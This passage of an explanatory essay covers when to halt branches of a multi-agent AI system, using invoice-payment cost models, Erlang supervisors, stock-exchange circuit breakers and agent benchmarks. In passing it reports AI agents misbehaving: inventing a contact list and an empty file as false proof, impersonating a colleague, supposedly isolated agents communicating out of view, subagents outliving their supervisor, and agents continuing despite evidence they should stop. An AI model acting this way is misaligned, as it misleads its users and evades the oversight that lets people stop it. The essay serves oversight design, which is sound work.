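Now suppose the sign-in log shows that someone may have stolen the password all branches use to reach the database. The thief could have changed any account, so the company puts q at 0.3 for every branch it has no other reason to suspect.

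| Branch | q | Expected loss if it runs on | Cost of halting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit payments, which depend on the first branch | 0.9 | $900 | $100 | Halt |
| Each of the other nineteen, with no sign of a shared fault | 0.02 | $20 | $100 | Run on |
| Each of the other nineteen, with a suspected stolen password | 0.3 | $300 | $100 | Halt |

The same alarm can therefore justify halting one branch and its dependents or halting everything, depending on what else the company knows. The suspected theft makes the wider halt worthwhile even though the company still thinks the nineteen branches are probably unaffected.

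The threshold also depends on how long the diagnosis takes, because restarting costs the same after a short halt as after a long one. If the diagnosis takes five minutes instead of thirty, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.35. If it takes less than about 95 seconds, halting another branch costs more than the damage the halt could prevent, even if that branch is certainly affected. As the diagnosis gets longer, the threshold falls towards c/L, which is 0.05 here. A company should therefore halt more branches when it expects the diagnosis to take all day than when a phone call could settle the problem.

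The rule treats an expected loss of $20 the same as a certain loss of $20, which may be unwise when the branches share a database. At q = 0.02, the nineteen branches have a combined expected loss of $380, but this reflects a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $19,000 between them. A company that couldn't absorb a $19,000 loss might sensibly halt them at a lower q.

The hourly loss may also grow during diagnosis. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in a team of agents and corrected it at different stages. Correcting it at the second step left an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work, compared with 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. By then, later agents had built on the error. If a branch has many dependents, L should include the work they will have to redo.

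### How likely another branch is to be affected

The costs are fairly easy to estimate from past jobs, but q is not. For dependents, the graph gives a starting point. Xie and colleagues model each handoff as a chance β that an agent will adopt an error it receives. An agent that receives work from several others adopts the error if at least one of them passes it on, so the chance is:

1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…

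Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the chances that each of those other agents already has the error. When the researchers fitted this model to their experiments, β was 0.92 for agents in a chain and 0.37 for agents that all talked to each other. In a chain, the agent after an affected one would have a q of 0.92, and the next about 0.85. In a group where all the agents talk to each other, an agent with three affected neighbours would have a q of about 0.75 after one round.

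These values come from one plausible planted error, a notice about a change of data source. Agents may reject a more obvious mistake, but they are not good at spotting errors that look normal. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery rates fell by around 37% when a tool returned well-formed but wrong data. A wrong bank account number in the right format is an error of this kind.

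A company with records of past runs can use them to estimate the risk instead. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a model that learns how a correct or incorrect agent affects the one that receives its work, then passes the risk estimates along the graph. Tracking risk over several steps helped only a little, adding 0.03 in sequential systems to a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

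The arrows show little about branches that share data, credentials or instructions. For these, it helps to list the possible causes and the branches each one would affect. A clerk's missing form affects one supplier. Corrupted data affects the branches that read it after the corruption, so the time of each lookup matters, and Airlock's tracing accounts for this. A stolen password affects everything it opens, and a flawed instruction affects every branch that received it. For each branch, q is the chance that a cause is real times the chance that it would affect that branch, summed over all the causes.

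Errors can also spread through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, the AI Village, in which agents from several companies worked together on an event in 2025. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

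Separating the branches doesn't reduce q to zero either, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating.

A second alarm of the same kind should raise q sharply. Return to the nineteen branches at q = 0.02, before any suspicion of theft, and suppose another one reports a changed account with no record. If the first problem was local, the chance of such a report within the half hour might be 5%. If the whole database is at fault, it might be 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

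(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

That is well above the threshold of 0.1, so all the branches that read the database should halt. These figures are also invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Two similar alarms justify a much wider halt than one, if the second is independent evidence.

### Whether copies of one model fail independently

Two branches running on the same model may raise the same alarm because they share a weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that such agents can fail on the same input at the same time without influencing each other.

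*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. Fixed rules were used to score the results. When both agents ran on the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time. If each agent failed a third of the tasks independently, that figure would be 20%.

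Part of that overlap could come from errors the first agent passed to the second. But the link between their failures weakened significantly when the second agent ran on a different model, in this arrangement and two others, so the shared model seems to be part of the cause. Choosing a different model from another company, rather than the same one, made no significant further difference.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a change of model may help less than expected. They tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that happens at a rate of:

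p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. In one of the paper's measurements, based on judgements read from each model's internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Those correlations would raise the rate to 4.2% and 3.3%, so mixing families helps a little but still leaves more than three times as many shared errors as independent models would have.

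Even that small gain was unreliable in the experiments. Shared errors fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them with one method of reading the models, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A less similar model may simply be less accurate. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Adding many different models doesn't remove the overlap in their failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. That estimate rests on few cases, but it suggests some inputs cause nearly every model to fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*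 (2026) likewise treats the number of providers or model families as a weak guide to how independent the failures will be.

There is little evidence on the other side. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), different models read hazard codes for seven chemical substances, and their answers went to a vote. If errors were independent, two particular models would have failed together in about three cases, but they never did. One of them failed on a single substance and the other on three, so there was a 4 in 7 chance that their failures would fall on different substances by luck.

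The 90% figure doesn't apply directly to the invoice branches, because the agents in that experiment worked on the same task, while the twenty branches have different invoices. When one branch misreads an unusual invoice, the others are at risk only if their batches contain similar ones. Searching for such invoices would give a better estimate of q than relying on the fact that the branches share a model.

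The shared model matters more for the second alarm. Suppose the database is fine, but the model tends to misread the database's change records, so a second branch has a 40% chance of raising the same false alarm. With 40% in place of 5% in the calculation above, the second alarm raises q only from 0.02 to 0.04, and the other branches should keep running. Before treating two alarms as proof of a database fault, the company needs a check that doesn't rely on the same model, such as a direct database query or a call to the supplier.

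### Hard cases

The estimate of q should allow for false alarms, since there will be many. If nine alarms in ten are false, even the deposit branch has a q of only 0.09, which is just below the threshold, so halting it on every alarm would do more harm than good.

A quick check is often a better first response than a wider halt. If a branch has a q of 0.3 and the check takes two minutes, letting the branch run during the check has an expected cost of $20, while an unnecessary halt costs at least the $50 restart. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is cheaper if the check has more than about a one in three chance of clearing the alarm. The branch that raised the alarm should still hold its own payment, since that costs almost nothing.

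A fault in the orchestrator is a much stronger reason to halt everything. Xie and colleagues planted the same kind of error in two systems where a manager agent directs the workers. The error reached every agent when it started with the manager, but only 9.7% of the agents in one system and 15.9% in the other when it started with a worker. If the evidence points to the orchestrator, q is close to 1 for every branch it directs.

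That evidence may be hard to recognize. Wang and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that planning errors often can't be traced to a single faulty agent. Conflicting assignments, or unrelated alarms from many branches at once, would be reasons to check the plan.

The orchestrator also normally passes on the order to stop. Reid and colleagues warn that subagents may keep running unnoticed after their supervisor has shut down. They recommend that a supervisor signal its subagents to stop when it shuts down, and that agents have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. If the orchestrator is faulty, the order has to come from a person or a separate program that can reach every branch directly.

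Some branches are dangerous to halt. For example, the company might also have an agent that controls the temperature of a cold store, where $5,000 of stock spoils every hour that nothing controls the cooling. If a faulty agent would cause losses of $2,000 an hour, c is greater than L and no value of q justifies a halt. The company first needs a safe substitute, such as an ordinary thermostat, which would make c small again. In the smart-home experiment, the order to block all device commands blocked every command from the healthy automation agent. That was harmless in a test, but might not be if the agent controlled someone's heating.

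Interrupting an action can also leave its outcome unclear. *SCOPE-DT* applies halts at the boundaries of steps that have outside effects, because withdrawing permission after a step has begun doesn't show whether it finished, failed or was only partly completed. Its controller records unresolved effects and requires separate permission for any repair. If the company withdraws a payment branch's permission during a transfer, someone has to check with the bank before the branch tries again.

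The other branches can often keep reading and calculating while their commits are blocked. One Airlock mode looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that keeps bad data from reaching a protected action. In the smart-home service, it withdrew only the assistant's permission to operate the lamp, so no faulty lamp command went through and the assistant could still talk to users.

The invoice branches could likewise continue to match invoices and queue the payments. Suppose that holding a branch's payments for half an hour costs $10 in missed discounts, and that the branch needs no restart. The threshold then falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The nineteen branches with a q of 0.02 should therefore hold their payments, although the same figures didn't justify a complete halt. Because this kind of halt costs so little, the company can apply it to every branch that reads the database as soon as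 the first alarm comes in.

It works only if the company correctly identifies which actions count as commits. By design, Airlock did not protect the assistant's replies, and about 33 answers based on the corrupted schedule still reached users after the late alarm. In the invoice job, an email telling a supplier that the money is on its way would have to wait along with the payment, and so would any note written to a shared file that other agents might rely on.

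## How software and stock exchanges limit a halt

The invoice company decided how much to halt by estimating how likely the fault was to affect each branch. Software engineers and stock exchanges often have no time for that, so they set rules in advance for how much to halt. Unlike an assembly line, both also run many things in parallel.

### Supervisors in Erlang

Engineers at Ericsson created the programming language Erlang in the 1980s for telephone exchanges, where a fault in one call should not cut off the others. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory and communicate by messages. Some processes, called supervisors, do none of the program's ordinary work but start other processes, called their children, and restart them when they fail.

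The programmer decides how many children the supervisor restarts after a failure. Erlang's *OTP Design Principles*, the guide to the language's standard framework, describes three main strategies:

- Under one_for_one, the default, the supervisor restarts only the process that failed.
- Under rest_for_one, it also terminates and restarts every process that it started after the failed one.
- Under one_for_all, it terminates and restarts all its children.

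Suppose a supervisor starts three processes for the invoice job, in this order: a lookup process that reads suppliers' bank details, a matching process that compares invoices with orders, and a payment process. The table shows which processes the supervisor restarts.

| Strategy | If matching fails | If lookup fails |
|---|---|---|
| one_for_one | Matching | Lookup |
| rest_for_one | Matching and payment | All three |
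| one_for_all | All three | All three |

If the processes can work independently, one_for_one is enough. In the invoice job, the matching process may fail while the payment process holds a partial result from it, so rest_for_one makes more sense. It restarts both and leaves the lookup process running. Programmers use one_for_all when restarting any one process would leave all the others unable to continue correctly.

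The start order is only a rough substitute for a graph of dependents. If a supervisor started a database connection and then twenty invoice branches, a failure in branch 7 under rest_for_one would also restart the thirteen branches after it, although none of them uses its results. Programmers avoid this by nesting supervisors. An outer supervisor with rest_for_one starts the database connection and then an inner supervisor, which runs the twenty branches under one_for_one. A failed branch then restarts alone, but all the branches still restart if the connection fails.

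Nesting works less well when dependencies overlap. If one group of branches shares a currency service and a partly overlapping group shares a tax service, no arrangement of supervisors fits both groups exactly, because each process has only one supervisor. The designers then have to either accept a halt that is too wide for one of the services or trace each dependency individually, as Airlock does.

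### When restarting does not help

Restarting a process often cures a chance fault, such as a dropped connection, but a corrupted file will make the process fail again. Supervisors therefore have a restart limit, which Erlang's *OTP Design Principles* calls the maximum restart intensity. The programmer sets a number of restarts and a period in seconds. If a supervisor exceeds that number within the period, it terminates all its children and then itself. The supervisor above handles this like any other failed child: it restarts the whole group or, if it has reached its own limit, terminates too. The halt widens at each level, and the entire application stops if the top supervisor terminates.

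The restart limit applies the earlier reasoning about second alarms crudely, because a supervisor counts all its children's restarts together. One failure in each of two branches counts the same as two failures in one branch.

Choosing the restart or alarm limit and the time period is harder for AI agents than for telephone calls. Erlang's default limit is one restart in five seconds. An agent that takes ten minutes to run into the same corrupted file would never exceed that limit, so the supervisor would restart it forever. A longer period causes trouble when there are many branches. Suppose each branch raises one alarm every ten hours, as before, and a second alarm from any branch within half an hour halts all twenty. Even if every alarm were false and independent, about 60% would be followed by another within half an hour. If a halt required five alarms instead of two, only about 2% of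 false alarms would set one off, but a real database fault could do a lot of damage before the fifth alarm. It would be better to count only alarms of the same kind, such as unexplained changes to bank details.

Retries also multiply across levels. If two nested supervisors each allow ten restarts, a process that keeps failing soon after it starts will run 11 × 11 = 121 times before the outer supervisor gives up. This does no harm if the process only reads a file, but a process that sends a payment and fails before recording it could pay a supplier 121 times.

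An Erlang supervisor terminates its children before itself, so they do not keep running unnoticed, whereas subagents may do so after their orchestrator has shut down. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, from a newer version of the guide, also lists an optional auto_shutdown setting, which lets a supervisor shut down the whole group when a child that the programmer has marked as significant finishes.

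The biggest obstacle to copying this for AI agents is that a supervisor reacts only when a process terminates. Erlang programmers often let a process crash as soon as it meets something unexpected, so a crash is a reasonably good sign of a fault. An agent that finds an odd bank account doesn't crash. It may well write a plausible explanation and carry on, and the supervisor wouldn't react. For any of these strategies to work, something has to turn the anomaly into a failure the supervisor can detect.

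### Cancelling the other tasks or letting them finish

Programs don't always try to restart a failed task. A program often starts several tasks at once, needs their results, and has to decide what to do with the others when one fails. Structured concurrency, a style of programming that several languages now support, gives a group of parallel tasks a common parent that cannot move on until every task has ended. If one task fails, the parent usually cancels the rest.

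Python can halt every task or only the one that failed. Its TaskGroup, added in 2022, cancels the remaining tasks when one fails, waits for them to end, and then reports the error. An older function, gather, can let every task finish and return a list of results and errors. By default, though, gather reports the first error immediately and leaves the other tasks running. This is the riskiest of the three behaviours for agents with access to a bank account, because the program that started them may no longer be waiting for them.

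Whether one failure should cancel other tasks depends on how their results will be used. To pay one invoice, a branch needs the purchase order, the delivery record and the bank details. If it looks up all three at once and the bank lookup fails, the other two are no use for now, and cancelling them saves some work. In the twenty batches, each paid invoice is useful even if another batch fails. A single job can therefore need both designs, so that a failed lookup cancels the other lookups for that invoice, but a failed batch leaves the other batches running unless the failure has a common cause.

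### How US exchanges pause one stock

The parts of a stock market are much more closely connected. A company's share price affects the prices of its competitors' shares, of funds that hold its shares, and of contracts based on those shares or funds. US exchanges have one rule for a sudden move in a single stock and another for a fall in the whole market.

The single-stock rule is called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). It sets a price band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and traders cannot buy or sell outside the band. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band for shares above $3 extends 5% above and below the average for large companies and widely traded funds, and 10% for most others. A large company's stock with an average price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes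 of the day.

A stock enters a 15-second "limit state" when the lowest price any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest price any buyer will pay rises to the top. If traders fill or cancel the orders at the edge in that time, trading carries on. Otherwise, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

This closely resembles Toyota's cord. The exchanges recorded 97,195 limit states in 2025, and 10,763 of them, about one in nine, became pauses. The proportion is similar to Toyota's, where about one pull in six stopped the line, by Flinchbaugh's account. An average trading day had about 43 pauses, mostly in smaller companies' shares, while thousands of other stocks kept trading.

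### How they halt the whole market

The market-wide rule depends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out three levels, each measured from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | At least 15 minutes, if the fall comes between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | The same |
| 20% | The rest of the day, whatever the time |

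The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day. If the index falls 7%, reopens and keeps falling, trading continues until the loss reaches 13%. This prevents a long decline from producing one halt after another, but the exchanges can't use their mildest measure again that day.

The market restarts in stages, with each part waiting for what it depends on. Each stock's home exchange holds an auction, which collects the waiting orders and finds a single price for them. Other exchanges wait for the home exchange or for new price bands, and options on a stock (contracts to buy or sell it at a set price) reopen only after the stock has a fresh price. Auctions at the New York Stock Exchange may take longer than 15 minutes if a person has to run them. On two of its sister exchanges, if an auction can't find a price within the permitted range, the system widens the range and tries again five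 minutes later.

Such procedures need practice. In 2019, while preparing for their first test of opening on the day after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for doing so, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They have since agreed to open as on any other day.

### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand small halts

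US share prices dropped sharply when trading opened on 24 August 2015. There was no market-wide halt that day, but InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 pauses in single securities. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks.

The halt might have come if the index had been up to date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces a summary of the findings by staff at the SEC, the US stock market regulator. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, and the value of its holdings at current prices fell 8%. The official index fell only 5.2%. It used prices from each stock's home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its companies in the index. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so it understated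 the market's fall.

A company could make the same mistake with agents. Suppose a status screen averages the error rates of twenty branches, several of which have halted. If the screen keeps using their last reports from before the fault, the average will look reassuringly low because the worst branches have stopped reporting. The screen should treat a halted branch's error rate as unknown, and perhaps treat the halt as a warning.

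The missing halt may not have done any harm. The tracking fund reached its low by 9:35 and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt would have lasted longer than the worst of the fall. The more serious trouble was in exchange-traded funds. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, saying that some traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

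Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is difficult when many of the holdings have not opened for trading, because nobody knows exactly what they are worth or can easily sell them. Pausing trading in the fund also interrupts this process. But missing prices cannot fully explain the price swings, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on time.

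Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, looked for what the paused funds had in common. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in trading were 7 times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders were 5 times as likely as the quarter that lost the least. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally moved with the S&P 500. The top quarter on this measure were 21 times as likely to pause as the bottom quarter, and the link remained after the economists allowed for the other two factors.

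Each fund was paused separately, but most of the pauses probably had the same cause. A rule that considers each part on its own will respond to a common cause with hundreds of small halts. It may also have to repeat them. The funds and similar products that paused did so more than three times each on average. A pause gives people time to correct a price but does not require them to. Eric Noll, a broker's chief executive quoted in SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, said that the professional traders who normally supply orders often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which kept the cycle of pauses going.

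Halting one branch of agents is difficult when another branch depends on its continual updates. An invoice branch can stop alone without disrupting the others. But suppose one agent sets a shop's prices from stock levels that another agent reports. If only the stock agent halts, the pricing agent will go on using old figures. The two should halt together unless the pricing agent can identify out-of-date figures and work safely without them.

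### March 2020: four halts of everything

Exchanges adopted the market-wide halt in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, it was used only once before 2020, in October 1997. In 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within a ten-day period, triggering the halt each time.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
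|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | 12% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The halts stopped almost all the trading they were meant to stop. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), which contains the New York Stock Exchange's account, reports that more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly. Trading in about 900,000 series of options then halted automatically. About 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts began, and the options exchanges cancelled them.

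The weak point was futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index, did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts changed hands in those gaps, and nobody cancelled them. That is a small number for such a large market, but the exchanges knew that CME depended on the call, and they had opened it each time before the index had fallen 7%. Without the call, the gap would probably have been longer.

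Futures and stocks also had different thresholds. On three of the four days, futures hit their overnight limit of 5% before the stock market opened, while stocks could fall 7% before trading halted. CME later raised its overnight limit to 7%. The exchanges also extended the stock halt to futures, a closely connected market, but CME agreed to reopen futures five minutes before stocks so that stock traders would have some idea of current prices when their own auctions began.

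The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It still recommended an independent calculation of the S&P 500, because the whole system relies on that one number. An agent system that relies on one monitor to decide on a full halt has the same weakness.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Critics argue that market-wide halts can cause the fall they are meant to contain. An investor who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell first, and if many do, the price reaches the threshold that triggers the halt sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect.

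*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by the finance professor Hui Chen and co-authors, gives the idea some theoretical support. According to MIT Sloan, the paper compares a model market with and without a halt rule and finds that the rule generally lowers prices, even though its purpose is to steady them. The best-known real case is from China in January 2016. A new rule there paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. With only two percentage points between the pause and the closure, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do it as soon as trading resumed. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the case can't show how much the rule added to the fall.

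The evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. Research by WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, used detailed trading records and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. On average, selling pressure eased after trading resumed. These findings call for some caution because WFE's members run the halts. The evidence is also limited because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. Traders had hardly any time to watch the index approach the threshold, although they had warning from overnight futures. The halt of 18 March is a better test because the index fell for about two hours first, but it is only one case.

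The magnet effect is therefore plausible when thresholds are close together, but there is little sign of it under the current US rules. It could matter for agents that work to a deadline. For example, an agent that has to finish a batch of payments by five o'clock might send the remaining ones early if it predicts a hold. The company can avoid this by enforcing the hold in the payment system without announcing it beforehand.

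### What agent systems do when a branch fails

Agent frameworks have their own defaults for handling errors. In the 2025 versions of LangGraph, a popular framework, branches that run at the same time count as a single step, so if one raises an error, the whole step fails and none of the branches' results enter the shared record. If the developer turns on checkpoints, LangGraph keeps the successful results, and only the failed branch has to run again. OpenAI's Agents SDK had a much narrower default that year, which turned a failed tool call into an error message for the model. The model then decided what to do next.

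LangGraph's default suits a job that needs every result, while OpenAI's keeps more work going but depends on the model's judgement. Both respond to errors that the software raises. The changed bank account raises no error, because the database lookup succeeded and returned a valid account number. To make either framework stop for it, a developer has to add a check that treats an unexplained change as an error.

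Agents working in parallel can still fail together if they share a resource, as Anthropic's theorem-proving project shows. Before the run with 1,000 agents, Martin reports, the team tried putting all the agents on one machine. The machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The agents may have been working on unrelated parts of the proof, but they all depended on the same machine. The larger run solved this by using separate sandboxes, so an agent that used up its memory could no longer bring down the others.

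The proofs needed a similar separation. In the earlier project, each mathematical statement and its proof had a separate file that the computer could check separately from the rest, so many agents could work without editing the same files. In the larger run, each agent wrote to its own copy of the project until it asked to merge its work, so the other agents could keep working when one proof failed the grader's check.

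All 1,000 agents still shared the database and the repository, and every request to these or to the AI model passed through one gateway outside the sandboxes. If the gateway failed, all the agents would presumably stop making progress within moments, however well their machines were separated. This also makes the gateway a convenient place to halt them on purpose. An operator could block merges there to keep unproved work out of the shared proof while the agents kept writing in their sandboxes.

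## Whether AI agents notice anomalies and stop

A gateway can halt a thousand agents at once, but someone first has to see a reason to do it. In the invoice job, the only witness to the changed bank account is the agent on that branch. Whether the right work stops depends on four abilities:

- noticing the anomaly, which here means registering that the account has changed and that no record explains why
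- judging that the anomaly warrants a stop
- stopping before the commit action, while the money is still in the bank
- obeying a stop that the orchestrator or a person orders from outside

An agent can be good at one of these and bad at the next. Researchers tested all four in 2026 and found that agents often had the evidence, sometimes described it correctly, and continued anyway.

### Noticing a fault

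Zhu and colleagues used ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks, to measure the 37-point fall in recovery when a tool returned wrong data. Each task is a dependency graph of tool calls. For example, an agent might have to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. The researchers listed every valid route through each graph in advance, then made a tool on the agent's route fail.

An explicit fault returns an error message, while a hidden fault returns correctly formatted but wrong data, such as a negative stock count. Either kind can be transient, affecting only the first call to a tool, or permanent, affecting every call.

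An agent recovers if it retries after a transient fault, switches to another valid route, or gives up when no route remains. In a quarter of the tasks, the tools form a single chain without alternatives, so the agent should stop after a permanent fault. The table gives the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
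|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Hidden | 28% | 18% |

Agents need little judgement to handle an explicit transient fault, because retrying is enough. They did worst on hidden permanent faults, such as a corrupted supplier database.

Including the warning in the prompt made a large difference to some models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a hidden transient fault from 7% to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%, while MiniMax M2.7 stayed at about 9%. Some models can evidently spot a bad value but don't look for one unless the prompt tells them to. Using a larger model may not help much. Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in the completion rate on fault-free tasks, but only a 5-point rise in recovery.

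Switching to another route can also be the wrong response. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent can finish the task by using another scanner or by uploading the file unscanned. ToolMaze avoids this problem because its alternative routes are equivalent by design, but a company's tools may not be. For example, an invoice agent that couldn't open the change records could take another route by paying without checking them.

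Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, worked backwards from 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An AI model read each run in full and recorded where the error entered and whether anything contradicted it. The typical error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

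The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, although two of its observations showed the mistake.

The researchers chose only failed runs, so their figures leave out every case in which an agent noticed an error and fixed it. Many of the systems are also old. The study is better evidence about why runs fail than about how often agents miss errors.

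A second model could watch an agent for anomalies. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the record of an agent's run and identify the first bad step. One of the three kinds of anomaly in their data is unwarranted continuation, where an agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished. They created examples by altering good runs, for instance inserting a "task completed" message and instructing a model to ignore it.

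The trained model located errors correctly 54% of the time, compared with less than 10% for general models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Those general models are small, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current ones. The main results also combine unwarranted continuation with the other two kinds of anomaly.

False alarms would be a problem for such a monitor. Half of the roughly 63,000 runs in the data were anomalous, and the detector's scores imply that it flagged about 17% of the normal runs. If only one run in a hundred were anomalous, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

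### Judging that a problem warrants a stop

A test of whether agents stop when they should has to count both missed stops and needless ones, or an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses paired tasks. In one pair, the agent has to check a registry and then write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file and the registry agree in the first version, but in the second the registry lists 2025, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

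An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%. Across 263 pairs and 17 models, the average score was 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%.

Gemini and Opus made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back in 65.4% of those it shouldn't have done, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. A company that pays invoices would probably prefer Opus, because a needless stop costs much less than paying a thief. The averages across all the models were 81% and 59%, so the models failed to stop more often than they stopped needlessly.

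In some pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started work. The table shows how often models got both versions in these pairs right.

| What the agent discovers | Average of 17 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary tool has failed | 56% | 76% |
| An unexpected risk | 55% | 74% |
| Two sources contradict each other | 28% | 40% |

The changed bank account belongs in the last row because the payment history and the database disagree. When models failed to hold back in these three groups, the reason to stop had already appeared in a tool's output 74% of the time, though they may not have noticed it.

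*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated diagnosis from action more clearly, and with newer models. It tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks modelled on factory quality projects. The tasks use rules from Lean Six Sigma, a quality-control method in which an analysis may go ahead only if earlier checks pass. For example, if a measuring gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the data, later analyses that depend on it are invalid. The researchers matched each decision to stop or change course with others at the same point in the work where the data justified continuing.

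The models made the right decision 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Poor diagnosis explains only part of this gap. In 272 of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course, it had reported the correct result of the check, but it still made the wrong decision in 201 of them.

The 19% is a harsh measure because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent never uses the result. Quality experts who read a sample of the final reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such decisions. The 47% estimate is probably more useful for the invoice job, where the harm comes from unjustified payments rather than unnecessary calculations.

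Agents may carry on partly because their instructions imply that stopping is failure. Peng and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that said a justified stop counted as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops and changes of course rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% without losing any correct continuations, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve. Twelve of the 13 models remained below 50% on correct stops and changes of course.

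Whether Astra's trade is worthwhile depends on how often a stop is needed. With the invented costs from the invoice job, a correct halt saves $900 and a needless one wastes $100. Even if every continuation Astra lost became a needless halt, the permission would save more than it wasted if more than about one decision in 35 needed a stop.

Stating the rules themselves had equally uneven effects. In a smaller follow-up, it raised DeepSeek's rate of correct stops and changes of course to 44% with almost no loss elsewhere, but cut Astra's rate of correct continuations by 42 percentage points. A company would have to test its wording on the model it uses, and again when it changes models.

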